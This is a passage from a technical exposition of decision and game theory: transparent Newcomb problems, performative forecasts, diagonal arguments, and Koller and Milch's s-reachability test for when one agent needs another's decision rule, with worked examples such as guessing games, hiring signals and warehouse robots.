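A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on this distinction. In Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent. One contains $1,000, and the agent can see whether the other, the main box, contains the million. One-boxing now means taking only the main box. There are two ways to state what the predictor does:

- *Unconditional wording:* the predictor fills the main box if and only if they predict that the agent will one-box.
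- *Conditional wording:* the predictor fills the main box if and only if they predict that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

MacDermott and colleagues use the conditional wording, which they credit to earlier work by Gary Drescher and by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. With a perfect predictor, the possible outcomes are:

| Agent's rule | Unconditional wording | Conditional wording |
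| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | Full, one-boxes | Full, one-boxes |
| Always two-box | Empty, two-boxes | Empty, two-boxes |
| One-box only if full | Full, one-boxes; or empty, two-boxes | Full, one-boxes |
| One-box only if empty | None | Empty, one-boxes |

Under the conditional wording, the predictor only needs to know one entry in the agent's rule, so every rule leads to exactly one outcome. The contrarian agent in the last row sees that the main box is empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. The predictor was right that this agent would have taken both boxes if the main one had been full, but nobody can observe this because the main box is empty.

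Now suppose the predictor identifies the agent's response to a full box correctly 99% of the time. Under the conditional wording, the expected winnings are:

| Agent's rule | Calculation | Expected winnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box only if full | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
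| One-box only if empty | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues compare $11,000 for two-boxers with $990,010 for one-boxers. Both figures are correct, but the footnote with the calculation for two-boxers multiplies 1% by $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. As written, the calculation would give $10,990. The figure for one-boxers is $10 higher than the figure for an agent who always one-boxes, because it assumes that one-boxers take both boxes when the million is missing.

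The unconditional wording gives the same figures for the two constant rules but no answer for the contrarian rule. One-boxing only if the main box is full makes every prediction come true, which contradicts an accuracy of exactly 99%. An accuracy of at least 99% allows this rule, but the agent's expected payoff could then be anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000, depending on how often the predictor fills the box.

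Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two-boxing here, since taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the agent sees. The evidential argument for one-boxing no longer applies, because the agent can already see what is in the main box. An agent who follows either theory therefore always two-boxes and can expect $11,000. Given the chance, either agent would commit in advance to one-boxing on seeing the million. An agent who follows functional decision theory ignores the observation when comparing rules, so it picks the rule in the top row.

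### Banning contrarian rules

Another way to make the problem coherent is to keep the unconditional wording and restrict which agents can face it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a version of Transparent Newcomb in which agents may take the boxes only if their dispositions leave a correct prediction possible. This excludes the contrarian agent but not an agent who one-boxes only if the main box is full. The predictor can effectively make that agent's choice, and Meacham assumes that it is stingy in this case and leaves the box empty.

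That assumption reverses the ranking of the rules. Under the conditional wording, the best rule is to one-box only if the main box is full. With Meacham's stingy predictor, an agent that follows this rule gets only $1,000, while one that always one-boxes gets $1 million.

The ban does no harm to Meacham's own argument, which compares causal and evidential decision theory, since followers of both always two-box and are allowed to play. It causes more trouble in a MAID. A modeller who wants to show that the contrarian rule is not a best response in Transparent Newcomb needs to know what that rule would earn. In the open-guess game, the ban removes the chooser's best rule, the contrarian one, under which the guesser never wins. The chooser can then only pick heads, pick tails, copy the guess or randomise among these, so a guesser who tosses a fair coin will win at least half the time.

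The rules to ban are also hard to specify exactly. A chooser who opposes the guess 98% of the time is nearly as unpredictable as one who always does. A guesser can be right at least 99% of the time overall only if x or 1 − y is at least 0.99. If we plot the chooser's random rules as points in a square, with x along one side and y along the other, the rules that fail this condition cover 98% of it.

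In another of Meacham's examples, the ban excludes every deterministic rule that uses the prediction. An agent bets on baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Meacham excludes agents who would bet on the Red Sox after hearing "win" and on the Yankees after hearing "lose", because either announcement would be false whenever the Yankees are going to win. But the reverse rule, betting on the Yankees after "win" and on the Red Sox after "lose", fails in the same way whenever the Red Sox are going to win. Since each team wins some of the games, the only deterministic rules left for the whole series are those that ignore the prediction.

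### Announcing a probability

A predictor who can't correctly announce "heads" or "tails" might still be able to announce a correct probability of heads. Long before MAIDs were introduced, economists had a similar debate about whether published forecasts could be reliable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) replied that a forecaster could allow for this effect. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

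Let p be the announced probability of heads, and let R(p) be the actual probability that the chooser picks heads after hearing p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. If R is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because R(p) − p is zero or more when p is 0 and zero or less when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

Suppose a mildly contrarian chooser hears a forecast p that they will pick heads, and then picks heads with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 70% makes the true probability 30%, but a forecast of 50% is correct. A more determined contrarian could pick heads if the forecast is below 50% and tails otherwise. The true probability of heads, R, then jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p, so every forecast is wrong. If the chooser tossed a coin on hearing exactly 50%, that forecast would be correct, but the chooser need not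 do this.

Even a small jump can make every forecast wrong. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so every forecast is off by exactly one point. Perdomo's solution is to randomise. The forecaster announces 50% half the time and a slightly higher number the other half, which makes the average forecast equal the average outcome. Perdomo also proves that a learning algorithm can find randomised forecasts that pass a wide range of tests of this kind, however irregularly outcomes respond to the forecast.

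Randomising can make forecasts accurate only on average. Suppose a forecaster faces the determined contrarian and announces 49% and 51% equally often. The average forecast is 50% and the chooser picks heads half the time, so the forecaster looks accurate. But sorting the record by forecast shows that the chooser always picks heads after 49% and tails after 51%. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any forecaster could do there. Always announcing 0% or always announcing 100% would reduce it to 0.01.

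Continuous responses are more plausible for a crowd than for one person. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) models "hermits", who cooperate only if they expect the proportion of cooperators to be below a personal threshold. Each hermit's response jumps at that threshold. But if the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone believes a forecast that a proportion p will cooperate, then 1 − p will cooperate, so a forecast of one half is correct. A crowd's total can therefore be predictable even though every member is a contrarian. However, continuity in a simple market model does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists in general. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a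 very narrow class of data.

To find a fixed point directly, the forecaster has to know R, and R is the chooser's decision rule. The announced forecast is therefore another prediction that depends on the rule, which makes it a special case of the repair that MacDermott and colleagues propose rather than an alternative to it. Palacio-Vera stresses how much the forecaster has to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose a chooser normally picks heads 70% of the time, but with probability b takes notice of the forecast p and picks heads with probability 1 − p instead. Then

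R(p) = 0.7(1 − b) + b(1 − p), and the correct forecast is p = (0.7 + 0.3b) / (1 + b)

This is 70% if the chooser never takes notice, about 57% if they take notice half the time, and 50% if they always do. If a forecaster announces 50% because they wrongly believe the chooser always takes notice, and the chooser takes notice only half the time, the chooser will pick heads 60% of the time.

A forecaster who doesn't know R might find the fixed point by trial and error, announcing the last observed frequency each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem about such repeated updating. For a single probability and squared error, it implies that the forecasts converge if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome. When b is one half, each error is half the size of the last. When b is 1, the forecasts alternate forever, for example between 70% and 30%.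 Even when this method succeeds, the forecaster has learned about the chooser's rule from earlier choices.

A forecaster may also have reasons not to announce the correct probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines forecasters rewarded by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts have the best expected score if they don't influence the outcome. When forecasts do influence the outcome, the one with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, even if there is only one fixed point and people respond weakly to the forecast. For example, suppose the chooser tends to follow forecasts and picks heads with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the announced probability of heads. The correct forecast is 60%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100%, the chooser picks heads 80% of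 the time and the expected squared error falls to 0.20. A forecaster who wants to minimise that error will exaggerate because this makes the chooser easier to predict.

### Agents who work out the prediction for themselves

If the predictor hides the prediction, the link P → D disappears, but an agent who can work out what the prediction must be can still act against it. Suppose the predictor is a computer program that reads an agent's code and outputs the action the agent will take. An agent could be written to run this program on its own code and then do the opposite of whatever it outputs. If the output is "heads", the agent picks tails, so the prediction is wrong. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, it has to simulate the agent running the predictor, which is simulating the agent, and so on without end, so it never outputs a prediction.

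This is called a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Alan Turing used a similar one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) describes a version about a being that can predict the whole future of the universe. Someone asks the being whether it will fail to answer "yes" to this question. "Yes" would be false because the being would have answered "yes", and "no" would be false because it would have failed to.

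habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, uses the idea to describe conflicts between unequal opponents. The stronger agent simulates the weaker one, finds out which of its own moves the weaker one has prepared for, and makes a different move. habryka concludes that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot also predict the first.

The diagonal argument shows that no predictor can be right about every possible agent, because one of those agents does the opposite of what the predictor outputs. Particular agents may still be easy to predict, just as it is often easy to prove that a particular program halts. If two agents' programs both consist of the instruction "pick heads", each agent can read the other's code and predict it perfectly. The contradiction appears only when one agent acts against the other's prediction, which isn't always worth doing. Acting against the prediction wins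 every round of the open-guess game, but in Transparent Newcomb under the conditional wording it reduces the agent's expected winnings from $990,010 to $10,010.

A predictor can also defend itself by randomising. A chooser who simulates a guesser in the hidden-guess game can learn that the guesser tosses a fair coin, but not how the coin will land, so the guesser still wins half the time. habryka lists unpredictability as a defence for a weaker agent, along with ignoring information sources that the opponent can control.

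In a mechanised graph, a chooser who simulates the guesser responds to the guesser's rule, G̃, rather than to the guess. If the guesser also responds to the chooser's rule, C̃, the graph contains the cycle C̃ → G̃ → C̃. The model allows this cycle because it is between mechanism variables.

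## Finding whose decision rules an agent needs to know

Learning another agent's decision rule is worth the effort only if the rule affects what one should do. Koller and Milch give a graphical test for this that uses the ordinary graph of a game, without mechanism variables. For each pair of decisions, the test shows whether the best rule at one can depend on the rule at the other.

### Strategic reliance

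Koller and Milch call this dependence strategic reliance. Decision D relies on decision E if there are two complete sets of decision rules for the game that differ only at E, and some rule for D is optimal alongside one set but not the other. In the hidden-guess version of the guessing game, "heads" is the best guess against a chooser who always picks heads, but not against one who always picks tails. Only the chooser's rule has changed, so the guesser's decision relies on the chooser's. Because the definition holds all other rules fixed, it tests whether an agent that already knew those rules would still need to know the one at E.

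Taken literally, this definition is too broad. In the open-guess version, a chooser who always picks tails wins every round against a guesser who always names heads and loses every round against one who always names tails, so by the definition the chooser's decision relies on the guesser's. Yet the rule "oppose" wins against every guesser, so the chooser can play perfectly without knowing anything about the guesser's rule.

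Hammond and colleagues in 2021, and later Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, give a narrower version that they credit to Koller and Milch. When the rule at E changes, the agent at D may repair its old rule by changing its responses to observations that never occurred before. D relies on E only if no such repair makes the rule optimal again. The chooser can repair "always tails" by answering the guess "tails" with heads. This turns the rule into "oppose", so the chooser does not rely on the guesser after all. (Both works print the condition in terms of observations that never occur after the change. It would then have no effect, because new responses to observations that never occur cannot improve a rule.)

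### The s-reachability test

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing payoffs for every combination of rules, and a single landowner in the road game has trillions of them. Koller and Milch's test needs only the graph. To find out whether D relies on E:

1. Add a dummy parent Ê to E, with a single arrow Ê → E. Its values are the decision rules that the agent at E might use.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes when deciding at D, as known.
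3. Pick out the utility nodes that belong to the agent at D and lie downstream of D.
4. Look for an active path from Ê to any of these utility nodes. If there is one, E is s-reachable from D.

The dummy parent is the decision-rule variable Ẽ without any arrows into it. The other steps follow from what a best response is. After observing o, the agent at D should take the action d that maximises

E[own downstream payoffs | D = d, observations = o]

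The rule at E can affect this choice only if it can change the distribution of those payoffs given d and o. Koller and Milch then use a 1990 result on Bayesian networks by Geiger, Verma and Pearl. Under this result, the distribution at a node can affect a conditional probability only if there is an active path from a new parent of that node to the variables in question.

Payoffs that are not downstream of D don't count because the agent cannot influence them. Suppose the guesser in the hidden-guess game has also bet a friend that the choice will be heads. The bet gives the guesser a second utility node, which depends on the choice but not on the guess. The guesser can therefore ignore the bet when deciding what to guess, even if they care a great deal about winning it.

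Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound: if E is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on E, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. The result holds for the narrower definition of reliance but not for the literal one, as the open-guess game shows. They also prove a weaker form of completeness: if E is s-reachable from D, then D relies on E in at least one game with the same graph, though not necessarily in the game at hand.

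The prisoner's dilemma has the same graph as the hidden-guess game, since in both games each player moves without seeing the other's move and both moves affect both payoffs. Each decision is therefore s-reachable from the other. But neither prisoner needs to know the other's decision rule, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. In the hidden-guess game each player does need to know the other's rule, so no test that uses only the graph can distinguish the two games.

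The Bayes-Ball algorithm, which traces active paths through a graph, finds every decision that D relies on and takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Repeating this for each decision takes time that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Checking decisions in pairs is enough, because Koller and Milch prove that if D relies on none of the decisions in a group individually, then changing the rules at all of them together cannot make an optimal rule for D suboptimal.

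The results form the relevance graph, which has a node for each decision and an arrow E → D if D relies on E. Milch and Koller (2008) mention in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* that the original 2001 definition drew the arrows the other way and that the 2003 journal version reversed them. The newer direction has the advantage of matching the arrows between mechanism variables, where Ẽ → D̃ means that the rule at D responds to the rule at E.

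### The three versions of the guessing game

In the hidden-guess version, the guesser knows only their own guess, G. The path Ĉ → C → M from the chooser's dummy parent to the guesser's payoff is active because the guesser does not know the choice. Likewise, the path Ĝ → G → N is active because the chooser does not know the guess. Each decision therefore relies on the other.

In the open-guess version, the guesser still decides without knowing the choice, so Ĉ → C → M remains active. But the chooser now knows G. Every path from Ĝ starts with Ĝ → G and continues along an arrow out of G, and knowing G blocks all of these chains. The guesser therefore relies on the chooser, but not vice versa. In the open-choice version, the roles are reversed.

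| Version | Information link | Guesser relies on chooser's rule | Chooser relies on guesser's rule | Relevance graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden guess | None | Yes | Yes | C → G and G → C |
| Open guess | G → C | Yes | No | C → G |
| Open choice | C → G | No | Yes | G → C |

When one player sees the other's move, the arrow in the relevance graph runs in the opposite direction to the information link. The player who moves first needs to know the other's decision rule, because the best move depends on how the other will respond. The second player can respond to the move itself without knowing the rule behind it. Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper has a similar example with two self-driving taxis, which stop one after the other outside either an expensive hotel or a cheap one. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for passengers. The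 second taxi can see where the first has stopped, so it doesn't need to know the first's policy, but the first needs to know the second's. If the second always stops at the expensive hotel, for example, the first should choose the cheap one.

Knowing a decision rule may not help an agent that relies on it. In the open-guess game, for example, the guesser loses every round even if it knows that the chooser is contrarian.

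Reliance isn't always mutual when agents move at the same time, either. Suppose the chooser in the hidden-guess game gets a payoff of 1 for picking heads, whatever the guess. This removes the arrow G → N, which breaks the only active path from Ĝ to the chooser's payoff. The chooser then doesn't need to know the guesser's decision rule, although the guesser still relies on the chooser's.

When an agent relies on another's rule, it may have to consider things that would otherwise be irrelevant. In an example by Milch and Koller, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star, who wants to avoid the robot. This is the hidden-guess game with restaurants instead of coins, except that both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign. The sign affects neither agent's payoff. But if the robot's rule is to go wherever the sign is prettier, the star should go to the other restaurant,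 so he cannot safely ignore the sign unless he knows the robot ignores it.

Liu and colleagues use relevance graphs to compare ways of coordinating a team of learning agents. If the agents have no outside guidance, the graph has a cycle, as in the hidden-guess game. In their designs, the graph has no cycle if an outside signal guides every agent, or if it guides only one agent and the others respond to that agent. If each agent learns from the outside signal alone, the graph may have no arrows.

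### When seeing the action is not enough

An employer who sees whether a worker has a degree has seen the other agent's action, just as a chooser who sees the guess has, but the employer may still need to know the worker's decision rule. In a hiring game like the earlier one, each worker is either good or bad, and only the worker knows which. This game simplifies Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling.

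Call the worker's type T, the decision to study S, the hiring decision H and the employer's payoff V. The arrows T → S and S → H are information links, and V depends on T and H. When testing whether H relies on S, the known variables are S and H. The relevant path is

Ŝ → S ← T → V

S is a collider on this path, so the path opens when the employer knows S. Nothing else blocks it because the employer doesn't know T, so the hiring decision relies on the worker's rule.

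To see what this means in practice, suppose 40% of workers are good. Hiring a good worker is worth +1 to the employer, hiring a bad one is worth −1, and not hiring is worth 0. The value of hiring a graduate depends on who takes degrees:

| Worker's rule | Share of graduates who are good | Value of hiring a graduate | Best response to a graduate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a degree only if good | 100% | +1 | Hire |
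| Take a degree if good, and half the time if bad | 57% | +0.14 | Hire |
| Always take a degree | 40% | −0.2 | Do not hire |
| Take a degree only if bad | 0% | −1 | Do not hire |

The employer sees the same action in every row, a completed degree, but should hire in only two of them. If a good worker takes a degree with probability a and a bad worker with probability b, hiring a graduate is worth

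(0.4a − 0.6b) / (0.4a + 0.6b)

This is positive if a is more than 1.5 times b. The employer therefore needs to know how much more likely good workers are than bad workers to take degrees, which it can't learn from a single worker's degree.

The employer can't infer the workers' decision rule from the overall proportion of graduates either. If good workers all take degrees and bad workers don't, 40% of workers are graduates. The proportion is also 40% if workers of both types take degrees with probability 0.4, but then hiring a graduate is worth −0.2. To tell these two rules apart, the employer must find out how workers of each type behave, for instance by following up earlier hires.

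The employer would no longer need to know the worker's rule if an interview revealed the worker's type, because knowing T blocks the path. The same would be true if workers had to decide on a degree before learning their own type. There would then be no arrow T → S, and 40% of graduates would be good whatever the rule.

When one agent observes another's action, any active path from the dummy parent must pass through something the other agent observed. If the observer knows all of those observations too, no such path exists, and the action can replace the decision rule. It can also replace the rule when the observer knows less, as long as the missing information is irrelevant to the observer's payoff.

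Koller and Milch use this fact for decisions made by the same agent. If the agent remembers its earlier action and everything it knew at the time, its later decision does not rely on the earlier one. An agent that forgets may have to model its own decision rules. Milch and Koller describe a movie star who chooses a restaurant on two nights a week apart. He benefits somewhat from picking the same one both times, but on the second night he cannot remember where he went on the first, so each decision relies on his rule at the other.

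In another of Koller and Milch's examples, one agent sees the other's action but still needs to know the decision rule behind it, while the other agent needs to know neither. Alice wants an ocean view from the patio she is planning, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She may poison it. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he may call a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came but can't see how healthy the tree is.

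Bob does not need to know Alice's rule for poisoning the tree, even though he never sees whether she poisoned it. The poison can kill the tree only by making it sick, and he can see whether it is sick. Alice sees whether a doctor came, but she still needs to know Bob's rule when she decides about the patio. If Bob calls a doctor whenever the tree looks sick, she can infer from the absence of a doctor that the tree is healthy and will probably go on blocking the view. If he never calls one, she learns nothing from the absence. The hidden information here is the tree's health, which Bob has seen, whereas in the hiring game it is a fact about the worker.

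In the hiring game, the worker also needs to know the employer's rule. The worker decides on a degree before the employer acts, so the path from Ĥ through H to the worker's payoff is active. If the employer hires everyone, a costly degree is wasted. The relevance graph therefore has a cycle, as Hammond and colleagues find for their own hiring game. The cycle remains even though the employer sees the degree. Neither agent can choose a best rule before the other does, so Koller and Milch solve for such rules together.

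### What an agent needs to know and what a node depends on

The s-reachability test shows what a rational agent would need to know, while the path test shows what a particular node does depend on. An agent may fail to use a rule that it needs, or use one that it does not need. Here are four guessers:

| Guesser | Needs the chooser's rule | Guess depends on the rule by a path that avoids the choice |
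| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden guess: knows the chooser's rule and names the likelier side | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden guess: tosses a coin, whatever the chooser's rule | Yes | No |
| Open choice: names the side they see | No | No |
| Open choice: ignores what they see and names the chooser's usual side | No | Yes |

The last guesser is playing badly, since they could win every round by naming what they see. Their guess is still a model of the chooser's decision rule under the path test, which applies even to agents who play badly. The test also applies to nodes that aren't decisions, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem when the predictor has no goals. Such a predictor has no best response, so s-reachability does not determine whether it needs to know the agent's decision rule.

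The two tests can be used together when every agent is rational and knows the others' rules. In that case, if D relies on E, the mechanised graph has the arrow Ẽ → D̃. This arrow and D̃ → D form a path from the rule at E to the action at D that avoids the action at E, so D passes the path test as a model of E. The analyst can therefore use s-reachability to help decide which arrows to draw between decision rules, and then use the path test to check whether one decision models another. Because s-reachability guarantees reliance only in some game with the same graph, the analyst should still check the payoffs before drawing an arrow. For example, two rational prisoners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would defect without modelling each other.

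Even among rational agents, D can pass the path test for E without relying on E. In the road game, each landowner relies on the neighbour across the road and the neighbour immediately to the south, who will build later. A landowner in the first, northernmost row relies on the second row, which relies on the third, so a change of rule in the third row can affect what the first row builds. But a landowner in the first row who knows the second row's rules does not also need the third row's, because the third row's buildings do not affect the first row's payoffs.

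### Payoffs, probabilities and other kinds of rationality

Koller and Milch's relevance graph contains only decisions, but the employer's best response also depends on the proportion of good workers and on the employer's own payoffs. If every worker takes a degree, hiring a graduate is worth −0.2 when 40% of workers are good and +0.2 when 60% are. If the payoff from a bad hire is −0.5 instead of −1, hiring is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 even when 40% of workers are good.

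In 2021, Hammond and colleagues extended s-reachability to chance and utility nodes by attaching the dummy parent to those nodes as well as to decisions. In their 2023 paper, they use the mechanism variables of a mechanised game instead. They call a mechanism variable relevant to D if changing it alone can change the set of rules that the agent at D might adopt. Reliance on another agent's rule is then a special case of dependence on the game's parameters.

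For the hiring game, the extended test gives these results:

| Mechanism variable | Relevant to the employer's rule | Relevant to the worker's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportion of good workers | Yes | Only for types that may not exist |
| Worker's decision rule | Yes | – |
| Employer's decision rule | – | Yes |
| Employer's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Worker's payoffs | No | Yes |

The worker's payoffs are irrelevant to the employer for the same reason that the chooser's are irrelevant to the guesser. An employer who already knows which workers take degrees learns nothing more from their payoffs. The payoffs still influence the employer's rule indirectly, through the worker's rule.

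The entry about types that may not exist is there because a best response can prescribe anything for a type that never occurs. If every worker is good, a decision rule can prescribe any action for bad workers and still be a best response, but if some workers are bad, it must prescribe an optimal action for them. The set of best responses therefore depends on the proportion of good workers, even though workers know their own type and the proportion doesn't affect what either type should do.

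Under Hammond and colleagues' criterion for best responses, a mechanism variable is relevant to D if it has an active path to the agent's downstream payoffs, given D and the agent's observations. It is also relevant if it has an active path to the observations themselves, without conditioning on anything, because it can then affect which observations ever occur. The criterion uses a graph without arrows between mechanism variables and assumes the agent has some payoff downstream of D. Fox proves that it is sound and complete. The s-reachability test uses only the payoff condition.

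In the open-guess game, the extra part brings back the arrow from the guesser's rule to the chooser's. Suppose the guesser always names heads and the chooser's best response is "always tails". The guesser then switches to "always tails", but somebody secretly forces this guess to be heads. A chooser who knows about the switch may adopt "always heads", which is a best response to the new rule. That chooser sees heads, as before, but now picks heads instead of tails. The choice has changed even though the guess hasn't, so the choice depends on the guesser's rule by a path that avoids the guess.

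Under a stricter standard of rationality, the chooser has to respond well to every guess, including guesses that the guesser never makes. Only the rule "oppose" does this, so the choice depends on the guess alone, as the three-version comparison implies. S-reachability is based on this standard, which Fox and Hammond and colleagues link to subgame perfection. Subgame perfection rules out threats that an agent would not carry out if the occasion arose. So before applying the path test to a game among rational agents, the analyst has to specify which standard of rationality those agents meet.

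Other assumptions about how an agent chooses its decision rule lead to other tests. Hammond and colleagues list the probabilities that determine which rules an agent might adopt, then use dummy parents to find which mechanisms can affect those probabilities. For s-reachability, the list contains the probabilities of the agent's downstream payoffs given its action and observations. For plain best responses, it also contains the probabilities of the observations. For an agent that always chooses at random, the list is empty, so no other agent's rule is relevant to it, even in a game where a rational agent in its place would need to know them all.

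## Solving a game in which each agent models the other

In the hidden-guess game, each player needs to know the other's decision rule before choosing their own, so the mechanised graph contains the cycle C̃ → G̃ → C̃. To solve the game, the analyst treats the cycle as simultaneous conditions and looks for a pair of rules that meets all of them.

### Why decision rules may form a cycle

A cycle between an action and a prediction makes a model invalid because a contrarian rule then leaves no consistent probability distribution. A cycle between decision rules leaves the model valid, since any rule for the guesser and any rule for the chooser still determine a distribution over the moves in the hidden-guess graph and an expected payoff for each player. The cycle affects only which pairs of rules the players would adopt. If no pair meets the conditions, the model is still well defined, but the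 assumptions about how the players choose their rules cannot all be true.

For example, suppose both players must use deterministic rules:

| Guesser's rule | Chooser's rule | Winner | Who would rather switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | Heads | Guesser | Chooser |
| Heads | Tails | Chooser | Guesser |
| Tails | Tails | Guesser | Chooser |
| Tails | Heads | Chooser | Guesser |

If the players in the hidden-guess game can't randomize, the loser would always rather switch, so there is no solution. A perfect predictor facing a contrarian agent leads to the same contradiction. But a rule, unlike an action, can give heads any probability from 0 to 1, and the hidden-guess game has a solution once the players may use random rules.

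### Rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues call the conditions rationality relations. The relation for a decision takes the other mechanism variables and returns the set of rules the agent might adopt, such as all its best responses. A choice of rules that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule.

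By definition, a rationality relation must always return at least one rule, but this does not guarantee a rational outcome. In the table, each player always has a best response, yet there is no pair of deterministic rules in which each is a best response to the other.

The relations can also describe agents that are not perfectly rational, such as one that accepts any rule whose expected payoff is within some small amount of the best, or one that always acts at random. However, Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the true probabilities and payoffs of the game.

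### The procedure

A large game may contain only a few small cycles. Koller and Milch's procedure finds them and solves the game one piece at a time:

1. Use s-reachability to build the relevance graph, with an arrow E → D wherever D relies on E.
2. Put two decisions in the same group if each can be reached from the other along the arrows. A decision that is on no cycle forms a group of its own.
3. Order the groups so that each comes after the groups it relies on. Such an order always exists, because two groups that relied on each other would have been one group.
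4. Solve the next group. For a single decision, find the best action after each possible observation. For a larger group, find rules that are best responses to one another. Decisions in later groups can have any placeholder rules that give every action some probability, since this group does not rely on them.
5. Substitute the solution into the graph, which turns the solved decisions into chance nodes, then return to step 4.

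When no decisions remain, the graph is an ordinary Bayesian network. The analyst checks the result by calculating each agent's expected payoff and looking for a policy that would give that agent more while the other agents keep their rules. An agent with several decisions may need to change several rules at once to gain anything, so testing changes one at a time can miss an improvement.

In the road game, each landowner relies on the neighbour across the road and the neighbour to the south. The groups are therefore pairs of landowners who face each other, and the analyst starts with the southernmost pair. With 20 pairs, the analyst solves 20 two-player games instead of one 40-player game. If a group has several solutions, the analyst has to continue north with each of them, because they may lead to different solutions there.

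### Solving the guessing game

In the hidden-guess version, the two decisions rely on each other and form one group. Let g be the probability that the guesser names heads and c the probability that the chooser picks heads. The expected payoffs are

Guesser: gc + (1 − g)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + g(2c − 1)

Chooser: g(1 − c) + (1 − g)c = g + c(1 − 2g)

The guesser should always name heads if c is above one half and always name tails if it is below. The chooser should always pick tails if g is above one half and always pick heads if it is below. If c were above one half, g would have to be 1, but then c would have to be 0. If c were below one half, g would have to be 0, but then c would have to be 1. So c is one half and, by the same reasoning, so is g. Each side plays heads half the time and wins half the time.

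Neither player has a reason to prefer tossing a fair coin here, since every rule wins half the time against an opponent who tosses one. The guesser's rule has to be one half because the chooser would otherwise want to change theirs, and vice versa. As a result, changing the guesser's payoffs changes only the chooser's rule. Suppose the organiser pays the guesser 5 instead of 1 for a match on tails. The guesser is now indifferent only if c = 5(1 − c), so the chooser must pick heads five times out of six. The chooser's payoffs are the same as before, so g remains one half.

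The arrow M̃ → G̃ from the guesser's payoffs to the guesser's rule is still correct. It represents what the guesser would do if the chooser's rule stayed the same. If the chooser still tossed a fair coin, the guesser would now always name tails. To find out what happens when both players adjust, the analyst has to solve the game again.

The open-guess version has no cycle. Only the guesser relies on the other player's rule, so the procedure starts with the chooser, whose best rule is "oppose". Substituting this rule turns C into a chance node that always differs from G. The guesser then loses no matter what they name, so all of the guesser's rules are equally good. The game has infinitely many solutions, one for each value of g, but the chooser wins in all of them.

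### Best response and subgame perfection

Subgame perfection requires a good action even after observations that never occur, so it gives the open-guess game fewer arrows than best response does. Both standards still give the same solutions. If the guesser always names heads, for instance, "always tails" is a best response, but it can't be part of an equilibrium because the guesser would then switch to tails and win. Only "oppose" leaves the guesser with no reason to switch.

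They give different solutions in an example from Hammond and colleagues about two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, or slowly. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair any damage but costs energy and may get in robot one's way. The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
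| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols regardless of what it sees. Robot one would get only 1 by slowing down, and robot two would get only 4 by not patrolling. But if robot one did move slowly, robot two would be better off not patrolling, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out. It requires robot two to patrol after a quick move but not after a slow one.

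Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so any decision rule is optimal for it. Trembling-hand perfection, a still stricter standard, requires rules that remain optimal when the other agent occasionally makes mistakes. Robot one should then move quickly, because it gets slightly more than 2 on average if robot two sometimes fails to patrol after a quick move, and slightly less than 2 if robot two sometimes patrols after a slow move.

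### Games with several solutions

Battle of the Sexes is a standard example of a game with more than one equilibrium. Two people choose separately between the opera and a football match. Both want to end up together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football:

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: football |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

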